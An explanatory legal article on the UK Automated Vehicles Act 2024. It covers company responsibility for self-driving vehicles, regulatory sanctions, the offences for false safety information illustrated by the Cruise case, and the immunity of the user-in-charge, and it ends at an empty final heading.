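# The Automated Vehicles Act 2024: company duties, sanctions, user immunity and the marketing offences

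## Who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle under the Act

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out who is responsible for a vehicle that drives itself on roads in England, Wales and Scotland. It became law on 20 May 2024, but ministers have not yet brought most of it into force. The Secretary of State for Transport decides which vehicles count as self-driving, and a company then takes responsibility for how each one drives. The Act also covers driverless taxi and bus services, accident investigation, and the words businesses may use to sell cars.

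Road traffic law developed around human drivers. Speeding, careless driving and running a red light are offences that a person commits by driving, so police deciding whom to prosecute start with whoever was behind the wheel. Software cannot hold a licence, pay a fine or go to prison. It seems unfair to blame the person behind the wheel for what the car did if they were neither steering nor watching the road, but if nobody is held responsible, there is little incentive to make the car drive better.

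The government gave this problem to the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, the public bodies that review the law and recommend reforms. According to the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety standards, the Act builds on their four-year review, which ended in a joint report in January 2022. The commissions wanted the law to distinguish firmly between vehicles that help a driver and vehicles that drive themselves. While a vehicle of the second kind was driving itself, a company would be responsible for the driving. Anyone in the driving seat would become a "user-in-charge", who would keep some duties but be immune from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. Where nobody on board had to be ready to drive, a licensed operator would oversee the journey. Parliament adopted this structure and most of the vocabulary.

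### The self-driving test

A vehicle passes the self-driving test in section 1 if it was designed or adapted to travel autonomously using one of its features, and if it can do so safely and legally. The Act defines "autonomously", "safely" and "legally" separately.

A vehicle travels "autonomously" when its own equipment controls its motion and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the ...". A car that steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, however well, is not travelling autonomously if a person has to watch the road in case it makes a mistake. Those features are driver assistance, and the person remains the driver. A vehicle monitored in this way from a control room is not travelling autonomously either, because the definition covers any individual, wherever they are. "Equipment" includes software and electronic equipment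 outside the vehicle, so a car that relies partly on a distant server can still qualify.

"Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The Secretary of State judges what is acceptable, and on safety must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles that Parliament has approved. The judgement also depends on location and circumstances, so the same car may pass on a dry motorway but fail in a snowbound village.

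The Act uses the concept of a traffic infraction to judge a vehicle's driving when it has no driver. Under section 44, a vehicle commits a traffic infraction if, while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged, it does anything that would be an offence if an individual were in control, or that would make someone liable to a penalty charge, the civil fine for things like driving in a bus lane. Anyone applying this test must assume that nobody can prove anything about the imagined individual's mental state.

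A car that does 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone commits an infraction, because speeding requires no proof of what the driver knew or meant. A car that pulls out in front of a cyclist probably does too, since a court decides whether driving was careless by comparing it with what a competent and careful driver would have done. An offence that requires intention or knowledge does not count. The wording also seems to rule out defences based on what the driver honestly believed. This avoids arguments before a tribunal about what a neural network "knew".

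An infraction gives the Secretary of State a ground for acting against the company, if necessary by withdrawing the vehicle's authorisation, but it is not itself a crime by anyone. A vehicle can pass the test with a low but real risk of infractions, so ministers must expect a few, yet a single infraction is enough to permit action. The Act resolves this slight tension only by giving the Secretary of State discretion over whether to act.

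### Authorising the vehicle and its features

Even if a vehicle passes the test, the Secretary of State must authorise it under section 3 before it can be used on the road as self-driving. The Secretary of State can do so only if the vehicle passes the test on a road in at least some circumstances and meets the initial requirements in regulations. An authorisation can cover one identified vehicle or every vehicle of a type.

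The authorisation must also identify each feature that lets the vehicle pass the self-driving test. For each one, it must specify how to engage and disengage the feature, where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes, and whether the feature works with or without a user-in-charge. A user-in-charge is someone who is in the vehicle and in position to control it, but is not controlling it, while the feature is engaged. One car might have a motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge and a parking feature that does not. In that case, it must be possible to work out which feature, if any, was engaged at a given moment, because that determines who was responsible. The authorisation takes effect when the Secretary of State enters it in a public register, which lists the company responsible for the vehicle.

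### The duties of the two companies

That company is the authorised self-driving entity. Every authorised vehicle must have one at all times. Its general responsibility under section 6 is to ensure that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. If a software update makes the car worse at noticing motorcycles, the entity has to deal with it, even years after the sale. The entity should be of good repute and good financial standing, and competent to do what the regulations require. Section 6 does not specify whether the entity should be the car maker, the software developer or some other firm.

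Under section 12, the no-user-in-charge operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems that arise during a journey. It must meet the same tests of repute, financial standing and competence as the authorised self-driving entity. Regulations can require either body to collect information and share it with public authorities and private businesses such as insurers, provided the regulations specify the purpose of the sharing. They can also require each body to nominate an individual, with that individual's consent, to be responsible for the information it gives the Secretary of State. This nomination is relevant to the criminal offences about false safety information.

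Very few of these sections, though, impose duties on companies directly. Section 6 obliges the Secretary of State to impose requirements designed to achieve its objectives, but only "so far as the Secretary of State considers reasonably practicable". Section 12 is weaker still, because the Secretary of State *may* set up operator licensing but need only design it with the listed objectives in mind. A company can breach a regulatory requirement made under section 6 or 12, but not the section itself. Regulations, or the conditions of individual authorisations and licences, will set out how quickly an operator must get to a car that has stopped in a tunnel, how many cars one member of staff may look after, and how much money counts as good financial standing.

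There is a decent case for leaving the detail to regulations, since Parliament could hardly have set sensible staffing ratios in 2024 for services that did not exist. But this meant Parliament agreed to the principle of company responsibility without seeing the detailed duties, and it will have only a limited say over them later. Section 97 requires ministers to consult before making these regulations, but most of the regulations, including those on authorisation and operator licensing, follow the negative procedure, under which they stand unless either House votes to annul them.

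### One driverless taxi journey

Once the whole Act is in force, two bodies will be responsible for a taxi that carries a passenger across Leeds with nobody in the driving seat. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the vehicle for as long as it holds that role, whether the taxi is moving or parked. The operator is responsible during journeys it oversees.

If the taxi drives through a red light, that is a traffic infraction, and the entity is the natural one to ask why the system did this and whether the vehicle still passes the test. If a tyre bursts or the passenger collapses, the operator has to notice and send help, even though the vehicle may have driven faultlessly.

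In harder cases, both companies have duties. If the taxi stops at a junction and blocks an ambulance, the operator must get it moved, and the entity must find out whether the system cannot cope with sirens, a fault that every taxi of the same type would share. A dirty sensor that nobody cleaned before the journey is another such case. Sections 6 and 12 contain no formula for dividing blame, so the regulations will have to provide one or leave the decision to investigators. Neither section stops one company from holding both roles, which would mostly remove the difficulty.

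Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle with nobody in position to control it, unless an authorised feature is driving and a licensed operator is overseeing the journey. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone.

### The safety principles and the timetable

The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect, and both Houses of Parliament must vote to approve the first statement. By law, ministers must frame it with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that road safety in Great Britain will be better with them than without.

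People already disagreed during the Law Commissions' review about how safe self-driving vehicles should be. The commissions offered three possible standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Those who replied all agreed only that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. The commissions left the choice to ministers.

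The minister Simon Lightwood announced the government's draft statement of safety principles on 17 June 2026, in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. The draft sets the standard at careful and competent, the lowest level the Act allows. The government said it went no higher mainly because nobody has defined a higher standard in a measurable way and because a draft United Nations regulation on automated driving uses the same benchmark. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had thought the standard unambitious for machines that never get tired or drunk. The government replied that careful and competent is already well above average, because the average includes people who are distracted or over the limit.

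Nearly all of the ten principles that follow are about behaviour. Vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards proactively, take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision, and operate only within the limits of their design. The principles include no numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government may well be right to leave one out for now, because early British deployments will be too small to produce statistically significant results. Without a target, though, the promised improvement in road safety rests on an expectation that careful behaviour will reduce casualties. The consultation supports this expectation with research by the American company Waymo, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. That is strong evidence about one operator in American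 cities, but the government cautions that it may not apply to other operators or to Britain. The Secretary of State will have to report each year on how the vehicles perform.

Responsibility for keeping vehicles in line with the principles will rest with the authorised self-driving entity.

According to *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, the consultation was due to close on 9 September 2026, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027. A wider call for evidence, the UK government's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*, closed on 5 March 2026 and covered topics including authorisation, operator licensing and insurance. The government does not appear to have responded to either by early December 2026. In the official text of the Act, up to date to 11 June 2026, none of Part 1 is in force, including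 the test, authorisation and the duties of both companies. Ministers have little time to meet the 2027 target, because they still have to finish the statement, win two votes on it, consult on the authorisation process and make the regulations.

### Who answers in the 2026 passenger pilots

Passenger services can start sooner because ministers brought most of Part 5 of the Act into force on 15 May 2026. Part 5 allows the Secretary of State, or the Scottish or Welsh ministers, to grant permits for automated passenger services. A permit holder's service is exempt from taxi, private hire and bus legislation. In its consultation on the permit regulations, the UK government said permits could be used for trials with a safety driver, services without one before the full Act applies, and services in authorised vehicles afterwards.

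For a service that resembles a taxi, every local licensing authority in the area must consent. An authority counts as having consented if it does not answer within six weeks or refuses without giving written reasons. In London the authority is Transport for London. According to the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), Transport for London has promised guidance on how it will decide but has given no date. The committee wants the power to license these services moved from the government to Transport for London.

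To run a pilot without a safety driver, a company needs two things besides a permit, according to the Department for Transport's guidance for applicants, *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). It needs a vehicle special order, which exempts the vehicle from rules it cannot meet, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The Secretary of State must also list the vehicle as capable of safely driving itself under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The pilot conditions are much like the duties still to come under the 2024 Act. The operator must be able to detect and respond to problems during journeys, and must report serious occurrences within 24 hours of learning of them. An applicant for a passenger permit must show good repute and good financial standing. But these obligations come from permissions given to one company for one deployment, and no authorised self-driving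 entity is responsible for the vehicle.

If a pilot vehicle with a safety driver hurts someone, the safety driver should expect to be liable as a driver under existing law, according to the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026), a companion guide for first responders. Liability is less clear without a safety driver. It "may fall to the piloting organisation", and investigators will have to establish it case by case. The vehicle's insurer may have to compensate victims. Penalty charge notices go to the registered keeper, normally the company, and a police officer who takes manual control of the car becomes liable for its movements. This guidance does not bind the courts. The government is applying law written for drivers to a car without one, which is the problem the Law Commissions set out to solve.

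London's first robotaxi service does not raise the question of who is responsible for a self-driving vehicle, because a licensed driver sits at the wheel, ready to intervene, and stays legally responsible throughout. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026 in cars that Wayve's software drives. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that they used ordinary private hire licences. Transport for London approved up to 15 vehicles for one year, according to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026). Under section 1, these cars do not travel autonomously, since somebody is watching the road.

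When Popa wrote, no operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process, and none appears to have received a permit by early December. The regulator will have few powers over the first company that does. It can amend, suspend or withdraw the permit, or withdraw the special order. But the provisions that ministers brought into force in May did not include section 84, which provides for civil sanctions such as fines when a permit holder breaks its conditions.

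## Sanctions on companies and the offence of giving false safety information

If the driverless taxi in Leeds goes through a red light, the Secretary of State can act against the authorised self-driving entity, and also against the operator if the operator broke a rule that applies to it. Nobody gets points on a licence. Most of the measures are civil. The Secretary of State can order a company to fix a fault, compensate people or pay a penalty, and can take away the vehicle's authorisation. The UK Parliament kept criminal sanctions against companies mainly for those that mislead or obstruct the regulator.

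### Finding out what happened

Section 39 requires the Secretary of State to set up arrangements for identifying incidents that might justify enforcement, investigating their causes and deciding whether to act. The duty is to have a working system, so the Secretary of State can still ignore minor cases. Regulations can also require police forces and councils to report incidents they come across.

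The UK government expects two of its agencies, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency, to do much of this work as the "in-use regulator". It expects operators to notify the regulator of incidents, and companies to list infractions in their regular reports. In its call for evidence, the government asked how a company would know that its vehicle had committed an infraction. If the software fails to detect a red light, its log may show a normal journey, and the only evidence might be footage from a council camera or a complaint from a cyclist.

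Once the regulator knows about the incident, it can send the company an information notice under section 17, demanding, for example, the camera footage and the software's record of the approach to the junction. An interview notice under section 18 requires the company to provide someone to answer questions. That person must do, or have done, paid work for the company but needs no other link with the UK, so the notice can cover an engineer in California, who can be interviewed by video call if necessary. The company complies if it takes every step reasonably expected of it to get the engineer to attend.

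Section 20 makes it an offence for a company to disobey either notice, or to give materially false information in response to an information notice, unless it can prove due diligence. Individuals named in a notice also commit an offence if they fail to attend or refuse to answer without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly or recklessly give false answers. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

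Because the engineer may have to answer, section 22 generally stops prosecutors from using the answers against that engineer. But this protection does not cover prosecutions for the information offences. If an engineer admits at interview to having falsified an earlier safety report, prosecutors could use that admission in court, so the people who know most about a cover-up have a reason to withhold information.

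If notices have failed, would fail or would take too long, the regulator can ask a justice of the peace (in Scotland, a sheriff) for a warrant to search premises that the company uses. Investigators can then operate computers, copy data and require people on the premises to help them understand it. They can take equipment away only if they think copying would not be enough. A warrant lasts a month and normally allows one visit, and a police officer must accompany the investigators until they have secured entry. The relevant data may be stored elsewhere, and the government's call for evidence mentions cloud storage, proprietary software and encryption keys as possible obstacles.

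Separate inspectors may also investigate the same incident. Sections 60 and 61 require the Secretary of State to appoint them to investigate the causes of incidents in order to reduce future harm. They must not try to establish blame or liability. They can make non-binding recommendations but cannot impose sanctions.

### Compliance, redress and monetary penalties

Suppose the footage confirms that the light was red and that a van swerved into a bollard to avoid the taxi. The infraction alone is enough for a sanction, so the regulator does not have to show that the entity was careless or breached any regulatory requirement. Similarly, a human driver who honestly failed to see a red light has still committed an offence.

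The regulator can choose from three notices, and can issue more than one:

- A compliance notice under section 34 tells the entity to take steps that will make similar infractions less likely, such as correcting how the software recognises traffic lights.
- A redress notice under section 35 tells it to put right, or compensate for, any loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance to road users. The van driver could qualify, and so could the council that owns the bollard. If the notice orders a payment, the recipient can recover it as a civil debt.
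- A monetary penalty notice under section 36 tells it to pay a sum to the Secretary of State.

A penalty can grow by a set amount each day if the company is still failing to meet a regulatory requirement or obey an earlier notice. A penalty for running the red light cannot grow this way, because the infraction is over. But if the regulator orders a software fix and the company does nothing, a second penalty can grow daily until the company complies.

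The regulator cannot issue any of the three notices to the entity if the operator's failure to comply with its licensing requirements "wholly caused" the infraction. For example, the operator might have failed to clean the taxi's cameras every morning as required. The word "wholly" makes this exception narrow. If the software should have detected the dirt and prevented the taxi from setting off, the regulator can still act against the entity because its own system contributed to the infraction. The operator can receive a notice only for breaching a requirement itself or disobeying an earlier notice.

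Before issuing any of these notices, the regulator must send a notice of intent with its reasons and consider the company's reply. The company can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which can suspend the notice while it hears the case. Under Schedule 1, a company can argue that the infraction never happened, that the operator wholly caused it, that the regulator made a procedural error, or that the sum or the required actions are unreasonable. Taking every possible care is not a listed ground, but a company that did so could still argue that this makes the sum unreasonable, and the tribunal can reduce it.

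The maximum penalty is unknown. Section 36 requires the Secretary of State to set maximum sums for both the penalty and the daily addition in regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. Ministers do not appear to have made these regulations by early December 2026. In its call for evidence, the government considered three models from other laws: a share of turnover, as in the Gas Act 1986 (10%); a fixed sum, as in the Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 (£2 million); or the higher of the two, as in the Data Protection Act 2018 (£17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover). For a fixed limit, it offered respondents bands from "up to £10m" to more than £25 million.

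The third model seems the best fit. A self-driving company may earn little for years, so a penalty set as a share of its turnover could be close to nothing. A fixed sum that deters a start-up might have little effect on a global car maker.

According to the government, the regulator will try advice and warnings before penalties, and will choose a sanction based on how serious the incident was, what caused it, whether it had happened before and how well the company had complied in the past. The Department for Transport's *Research on automated vehicles and sanctions systems* (2025), carried out by the polling company Ipsos, supports this graduated approach and warns against relying too much on punishment. Its evidence is fairly thin, consisting of a review of other industries and 16 interviews.

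Ipsos also pointed out that responsibility for a self-driving vehicle may be spread across several companies, and suggested that sanctions might hold them jointly responsible. The Act instead applies its civil sanctions only to regulated bodies. If a supplier's faulty camera caused the taxi to miss the light, the entity would pay the penalty and have to pursue the supplier under their contract.

### Suspending or withdrawing the authorisation

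For a company with thousands of vehicles on the road, a suspension could cost far more than a fine. Under section 8, the Secretary of State can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the entity's agreement if the vehicle or entity has not met an authorisation requirement, the vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, or the vehicle no longer passes the self-driving test everywhere its authorisation covers. A variation might stop vehicles from driving themselves at night, or keep them away from a certain kind of junction.

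The regulator can suspend or temporarily vary an authorisation while it investigates, as long as it suspects that one of these grounds exists. In urgent cases, it can suspend the authorisation before giving the company a chance to respond. If one authorisation covers every vehicle of a type, suspending it stops all of them from being used as self-driving vehicles. The Leeds taxi could not then legally run without someone in position to control it.

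The exception for infractions that the operator wholly caused does not apply to section 8. This makes sense if the purpose is safety, because a taxi with a dirty camera is dangerous whoever should have cleaned it. The entity can appeal on grounds of fact or procedure, or because the decision was unreasonable. But Schedule 1 expressly lets the tribunal lift a penalty during the appeal and does not do the same for a suspension, so a company that eventually wins might lose months of business first. If the entity no longer exists, the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing a notice.

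### False, missing and destroyed safety information

All of this depends on the regulator knowing what the vehicles do, and the companies hold most of that information. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Bill [HL] Explanatory Notes* (2023) acknowledge that safety assurance will "rely heavily" on what the companies provide. According to the notes, the Law Commissions found that existing offences, including fraud, corporate manslaughter and health and safety offences, left gaps. Section 24 creates three offences meant to fill them.

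Under section 24(1), a regulated body, or a company applying to become one, commits an offence if it gives the Secretary of State information that is false or misleading in a way relevant to safety, even if nobody asked for the information. Section 24(3) makes it an offence to fail to provide safety information that a regulatory requirement or an information notice demands. Under section 24(4), it is an offence for anyone, whether or not they work for the company, to destroy, suppress or alter such required information, or allow someone else to, intending to prevent the Secretary of State from receiving an accurate account.

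Information is relevant to safety if it "would affect a reasonable observer's assessment" of how safely the vehicle is likely to drive itself or, for an operator, to complete a journey. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying that its own engineers thought a fault was trivial. Reporting 4 emergency stops in a month when there were 40 would probably affect a reasonable observer's assessment, while getting the car's colour wrong would not.

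Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company knew the information was false or incomplete. A company accused of either of the first two offences has a due diligence defence if it can prove that it took every reasonable precaution and was properly diligent in trying to avoid the offence. For example, it might show that one employee evaded a sound system for checking reports. The defence does not cover destroying or altering information, and would make little sense there, because someone who intends to deceive the regulator is not trying to avoid the offence.

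Making the accused prove a defence is controversial because a court can then convict someone who may well have done nothing wrong. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the presumption of innocence, and UK courts ask whether each exception is proportionate. Elsewhere in the Act, Parliament used a milder rule, under which the accused only has to produce some evidence of a defence and the prosecution must then disprove it. The argument for the heavier burden is that the company has the emails, test results and records of who checked what, while a prosecutor would struggle to establish what hundreds of engineers knew. That seems a good argument when the accused is a company, which can only be fined, but it is less convincing when the accused is a person who could go to prison for up to five years under section 24.

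### When someone is killed or seriously injured

Section 25 raises the maximum to 14 years. Where the underlying offence is giving false information or failing to provide it, the prosecution has to establish four things:

1. The accused committed that offence under section 24.
2. Proper information would have disclosed a heightened risk that a vehicle using a particular feature would be involved in a particular kind of dangerous incident.
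3. A vehicle using that feature was then involved in an incident of that kind.
4. Somebody died or suffered serious injury as a result of the incident.

If the accused destroyed or altered information, the prosecution must also show that this kept accurate information from the Secretary of State.

Suppose an entity's tests show that its cars sometimes fail to detect people in wheelchairs at dusk, and the entity leaves this out of its application for authorisation. One of the cars later hits and kills a wheelchair user at dusk. Under section 25, the prosecution does not have to prove that the regulator would have refused authorisation if it had known, or that the death would not have happened. If the car had instead caught fire, section 25 would not apply, because the missing test results had nothing to do with fires.

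The accused has a defence if it can prove that, by the time of the incident, the original offence had "no significant continuing effect" on the risk. It might show that it had replaced the faulty software across the fleet months earlier, or that it had given the regulator the full results and the regulator had let the cars continue. This defence largely replaces the usual requirement to prove causation, and it puts the burden of proof on the accused.

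### The nominated individual and senior managers

A company cannot go to prison, so only individuals can serve the long sentences. Under section 26, if a company commits an offence under section 20 or 24, the person it has nominated as responsible for the information also commits it. Prosecutors do not have to show that this person wrote the false report or knew about it. The nominated person has a defence if they prove that they personally took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent the company's offence.

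The court must ignore the company's due diligence defence when deciding whether the nominated individual is guilty. A company could therefore be acquitted because it had good systems, while the person it nominated is convicted for failing to use them properly. Section 25 also seems to apply to nominated individuals, since it covers any person who "has committed" a section 24 offence. If so, they could face up to 14 years in prison.

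This is a lot of risk to put on one employee. The Act does not prevent a company from choosing a junior compliance officer with no power to make engineers hand over test results, as long as the officer consents. The government says in its call for evidence that it expects companies to nominate "a senior person", and the regulations could require this. The role would then have some merit, because someone senior who could go to prison over a false report has a strong reason to read it carefully and enough authority to stop the company from sending it.

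Section 27 covers senior managers, meaning people who play a significant role in deciding how to run the company, or the part of it that the information concerns. They are guilty only if they consent to the company's offence or connive in it, which roughly means knowing about it and letting it happen. Because carelessness is not enough, a chief executive who never asks about safety reports may be safer from prosecution than the nominated employee who checks them badly.

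Under section 36(11), a company cannot receive both a conviction under section 24 or 25 and a monetary penalty for the same conduct. Whichever comes first rules out the other, unless the first is overturned, so a quick penalty could spare a company a much more serious prosecution. But the bar protects only the regulated body, and an individual can be liable if the company committed the offence, even if it was not convicted, so a company could apparently pay a civil penalty while its nominated employee stood trial.

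### How the offences would apply to Cruise

No court has applied these sections, but an American case shows how they might work. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to the company Cruise. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), the Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its detection system did not register that she was underneath, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. ArcaMax reported that her injuries were life-threatening.

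The next morning, Cruise employees described the crash to the federal road safety regulator by video call without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video of it, but technical problems stopped that part from playing. That afternoon the company filed a report that was supposed to describe events before, during and after the crash, but it left out the dragging. Employees gave the regulator the full video the same day, but Cruise never corrected the report, and a second report ten days after the crash did not correct the account either.

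Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and to cooperate with the authorities for three years. Prosecutors could revive the charge during that period if Cruise broke the agreement. California revoked its permit after the crash, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*.

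If a company did this in Britain, the obvious charge would be under section 24(1) of the Act. A report that a car hit someone and stopped gives a very different impression of its safety from a report that it then drove off with her trapped underneath. Prosecutors would not need to prove the intent that the American charge required. Information can be misleading under the Act even if it fooled no one, so the fact that the regulator had the video within hours would not in itself be a defence. A due diligence defence would be difficult, because employees had the video before the company filed the report. The spoken account that morning might be a second offence, since section 24(1) is not limited to written information.

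Section 24(3) would probably apply too, if British regulations required a similar description of the whole crash. Section 24(4) seems to fit less well because, although the company left the dragging out of its report, it handed over the recording rather than hiding or destroying it.

Section 25 probably would not apply, despite the severity of the injuries. It deals with information that would have disclosed a risk of a future incident, and its defence depends on what effect the offence still had when the incident occurred. Cruise made its report the day after the crash, so the report could not have contributed to the crash. Section 25 might apply if another of the company's cars had dragged someone the following week, though the company would presumably argue that the regulator already knew of the danger from the video. It could also apply if Cruise had known before the crash that its cars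 could lose track of a person underneath them and had concealed this from the regulator, but the U.S. Attorney's Office does not allege that it did so.

The Cruise case also shows why criminal penalties can only partly solve the problem of the regulator's dependence on company data. American officials had a reason to ask questions because they knew there had been a serious crash, and they had a video to compare with the report. British investigators will have search warrants and, if ministers make the regulations, reports from the police and councils. None of these will help much with a near miss that only the car's own sensors record.

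## When the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution

Helen, an imaginary motorist, owns a car with an authorised motorway feature that needs a user-in-charge. She joins the M1, engages the feature and starts a film on the car's built-in screen. Under Part 2 of the Act, prosecutors will not be able to charge her with speeding or careless driving for how the car then drives, but she will still have most of a driver's other duties. Like Part 1, the sections on users-in-charge were not in force in June 2026.

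### Who counts as a user-in-charge

Under section 46, a person is a user-in-charge if the vehicle and its user-in-charge feature are authorised, the feature is engaged, and the person is inside and in position to control the vehicle but is not controlling it. Helen is therefore a driver on the slip road, a user-in-charge once she engages the feature, and a driver again when she takes the wheel.

Somebody standing on the pavement cannot qualify for the immunity. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered including people who were outside the car but could still see it. They dropped the idea in their 2022 report because someone who has got out may well walk away.

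If Helen climbs into the back while the car is driving itself, she can no longer reach the controls, so she stops being a user-in-charge and loses the immunity. The law keeps treating her as the driver until somebody else takes her place or the feature is disengaged.

The definition of a user-in-charge does not mention being awake or sober. The UK government says in its call for evidence that a user-in-charge must be awake, stay in the driving seat and be able to take over when the car alerts them to do so. But a drunk person in the driving seat appears to meet all three conditions in the definition, so prosecutors could charge them with drink-driving but not with the car's speeding. Someone asleep is a harder case, because a court might decide that they are not "in position" to control the car.

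### What the immunity covers

Section 47 protects a user-in-charge from liability for offences "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven". The protection covers how the car uses its lights and indicators, but not the driver's condition or qualifications.

Section 54 lists all the most serious driving offences, such as causing death by dangerous driving, as offences about the way a vehicle is driven, so the immunity clearly covers them. A little oddly, the list includes causing death by driving while disqualified, so if a disqualified person engages the feature and the car kills a cyclist, they seem to be immune from that charge. Prosecutors could still charge them with driving while disqualified, which carries a much lower sentence.

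The immunity can also continue after the person takes back control. The Law Commissions gave the example of a user who takes over after the car has turned the wrong way into a one-way street. The user is then driving the wrong way, which is an offence however carefully they drive. Under section 47(3), they are immune if the offence results from something the car did earlier and does not also result from their own driving falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. A user who stops and turns round as soon as it is safe should therefore be immune, but one who carries on to the far end because it is quicker probably will not be.

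The commissions first proposed a stricter test, which protected the driver only if a competent and careful driver "could not have avoided the offence". The Bar Council objected that even good drivers do not always drive equally well. Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, pointed out that a person who looks up to see an imminent crash may react worse than someone who was already driving. The commissions accepted this and widened the test, and Parliament adopted the wider version. The UK government still uses the "could not have avoided" wording in its call for evidence, but the courts will apply the Act's wider test.

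Helen's immunity from a driving offence does not make the company guilty of it. If her car does 90 miles an hour, it commits a traffic infraction, for which the company "may be subject to regulatory sanctions", as the Department for Transport put it in its notes on the Bill, but nobody is guilty of speeding. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act*, a law firm's guide, is therefore misleading about offences when it lists the authorised self-driving entity among the new legal actors "liable for accidents and driving offences". French law does make the manufacturer or its agent liable for the offence instead of the driver, according to the Law Commissions. In Britain, a car could kill someone by driving in a way that would send a human to prison, and there might be no driving offence with which to charge anyone.

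### A ten-second handover

A transition demand requires the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set time, the transition period. Section 7 requires ministers to make rules designed to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that any lawful user, including a disabled user, can perceive the demand. The Law Commissions wanted vibrations as well as sounds and lights, because about one person in six has a hearing impairment. The car must drive safely and legally during the period, give another alert when it ends, and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

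The Act does not set the length of the period. United Nations Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping systems, sets a minimum of ten seconds, but a draft UN regulation on automated driving leaves manufacturers to justify their own figure. Suppose Helen's car allows ten seconds. At 70 miles an hour, it travels just over 300 metres in that time. As it approaches some roadworks, it issues a demand.

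| When the collision happens | What the car does | Is Helen immune? |
|---|---|---|
| A minute before the demand | It drifts out of its lane and hits a van. | Yes. She is the user-in-charge and has no duty to watch the road. |
| Five seconds after the demand | It brakes too late and hits the car in front. | Yes. The transition period is still running. |
| Twelve seconds after the demand, with Helen still watching her film | It stops in its lane with its hazard lights on, as its authorisation allows, and a van hits it. | No. Her immunity ended after ten seconds. |
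| Twelve seconds after the demand, with Helen still watching her film | It swerves into the next lane and hits a van, in breach of the requirement to deal safely with her failure to respond. | Yes. Section 48(2) preserves her immunity. |

If Helen takes the wheel after four seconds, she becomes the driver at that point and loses her immunity for the remaining six seconds, except for the narrower immunity for problems that the car caused. In theory, this gives her an unwanted incentive to wait until the last moment before taking over.

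Helen can lose the immunity without having committed an offence. If the car pulls onto the hard shoulder and parks legally, she has committed none. If it stops in a live lane, prosecutors could charge her with stopping unnecessarily on a motorway, and perhaps with careless or even dangerous driving. Under section 49, the law applies to her as it would to a driver who behaved as she did, and a driver who watched a film while the car came to a halt on the M1 would have little defence.

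The last two rows of the table depend on what the authorisation allows, and Helen is unlikely to have read the authorisation. A stop in lane may be dangerous and still comply with it. If the authorisation required hazard lights, and the van hit her car because they failed to come on, she would have a good argument that she was still immune.

She may also have failed to respond because she had a stroke. The Act has no special rule for this. The Law Commissions thought existing law usually protects drivers from conviction after an emergency they could not foresee, but that in England and Wales the rules are complicated and sometimes insulting. A diabetic driver who loses control after taking insulin without eating can plead automatism, meaning involuntary action, and go free. One who loses control because they forgot their insulin may have to plead insanity.

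A police officer's signal to stop can also lead to a handover. Under section 57, the car can respond by immediately issuing a transition demand and passing on the instruction, which binds Helen once she takes control or the transition period ends.

### Parking, tolls and tampering

Section 48 contains three more exceptions. Under one, Helen is not immune from a parking offence if she voluntarily leaves the car where it has stopped, even if the car chose the spot. Under another, she is not immune from offences for not paying a toll or charge, such as the London congestion charge. The Law Commissions thought the user should be responsible for choosing a route and paying for it, and the car for details like staying out of bus lanes.

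The third exception covers deliberate interference with the car's equipment. The commissions imagined someone blowing a hairdryer at a temperature sensor so that the car would drive itself in freezing weather. Helen loses her immunity if the feature is engaged outside its authorised locations and circumstances because of such interference, and she either did it herself or knows that somebody else did.

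Helen does not lose her immunity just because she engaged the feature in the wrong conditions. French law protects drivers only if they follow the system's terms of use, and some who responded to the commissions wanted a similar rule here. The commissions rejected this because manufacturers could write ever longer lists of conditions and leave users to decide whether the rain was "heavy". They thought the feature should not engage if the car cannot cope with the rain. This seems right, since the company knows far more than Helen about what the car's sensors can handle.

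Section 51 covers a blameless user whose car is no longer authorised. A suspension can take effect as soon as the Secretary of State notifies the company, so it could happen while Helen is on her way to Sheffield. If she could not reasonably be expected to know about it, the immunity and its exceptions apply as if the suspension had not happened. She would struggle to rely on section 51 if the car had displayed a warning all morning and she had ignored it.

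### What the user still answers for

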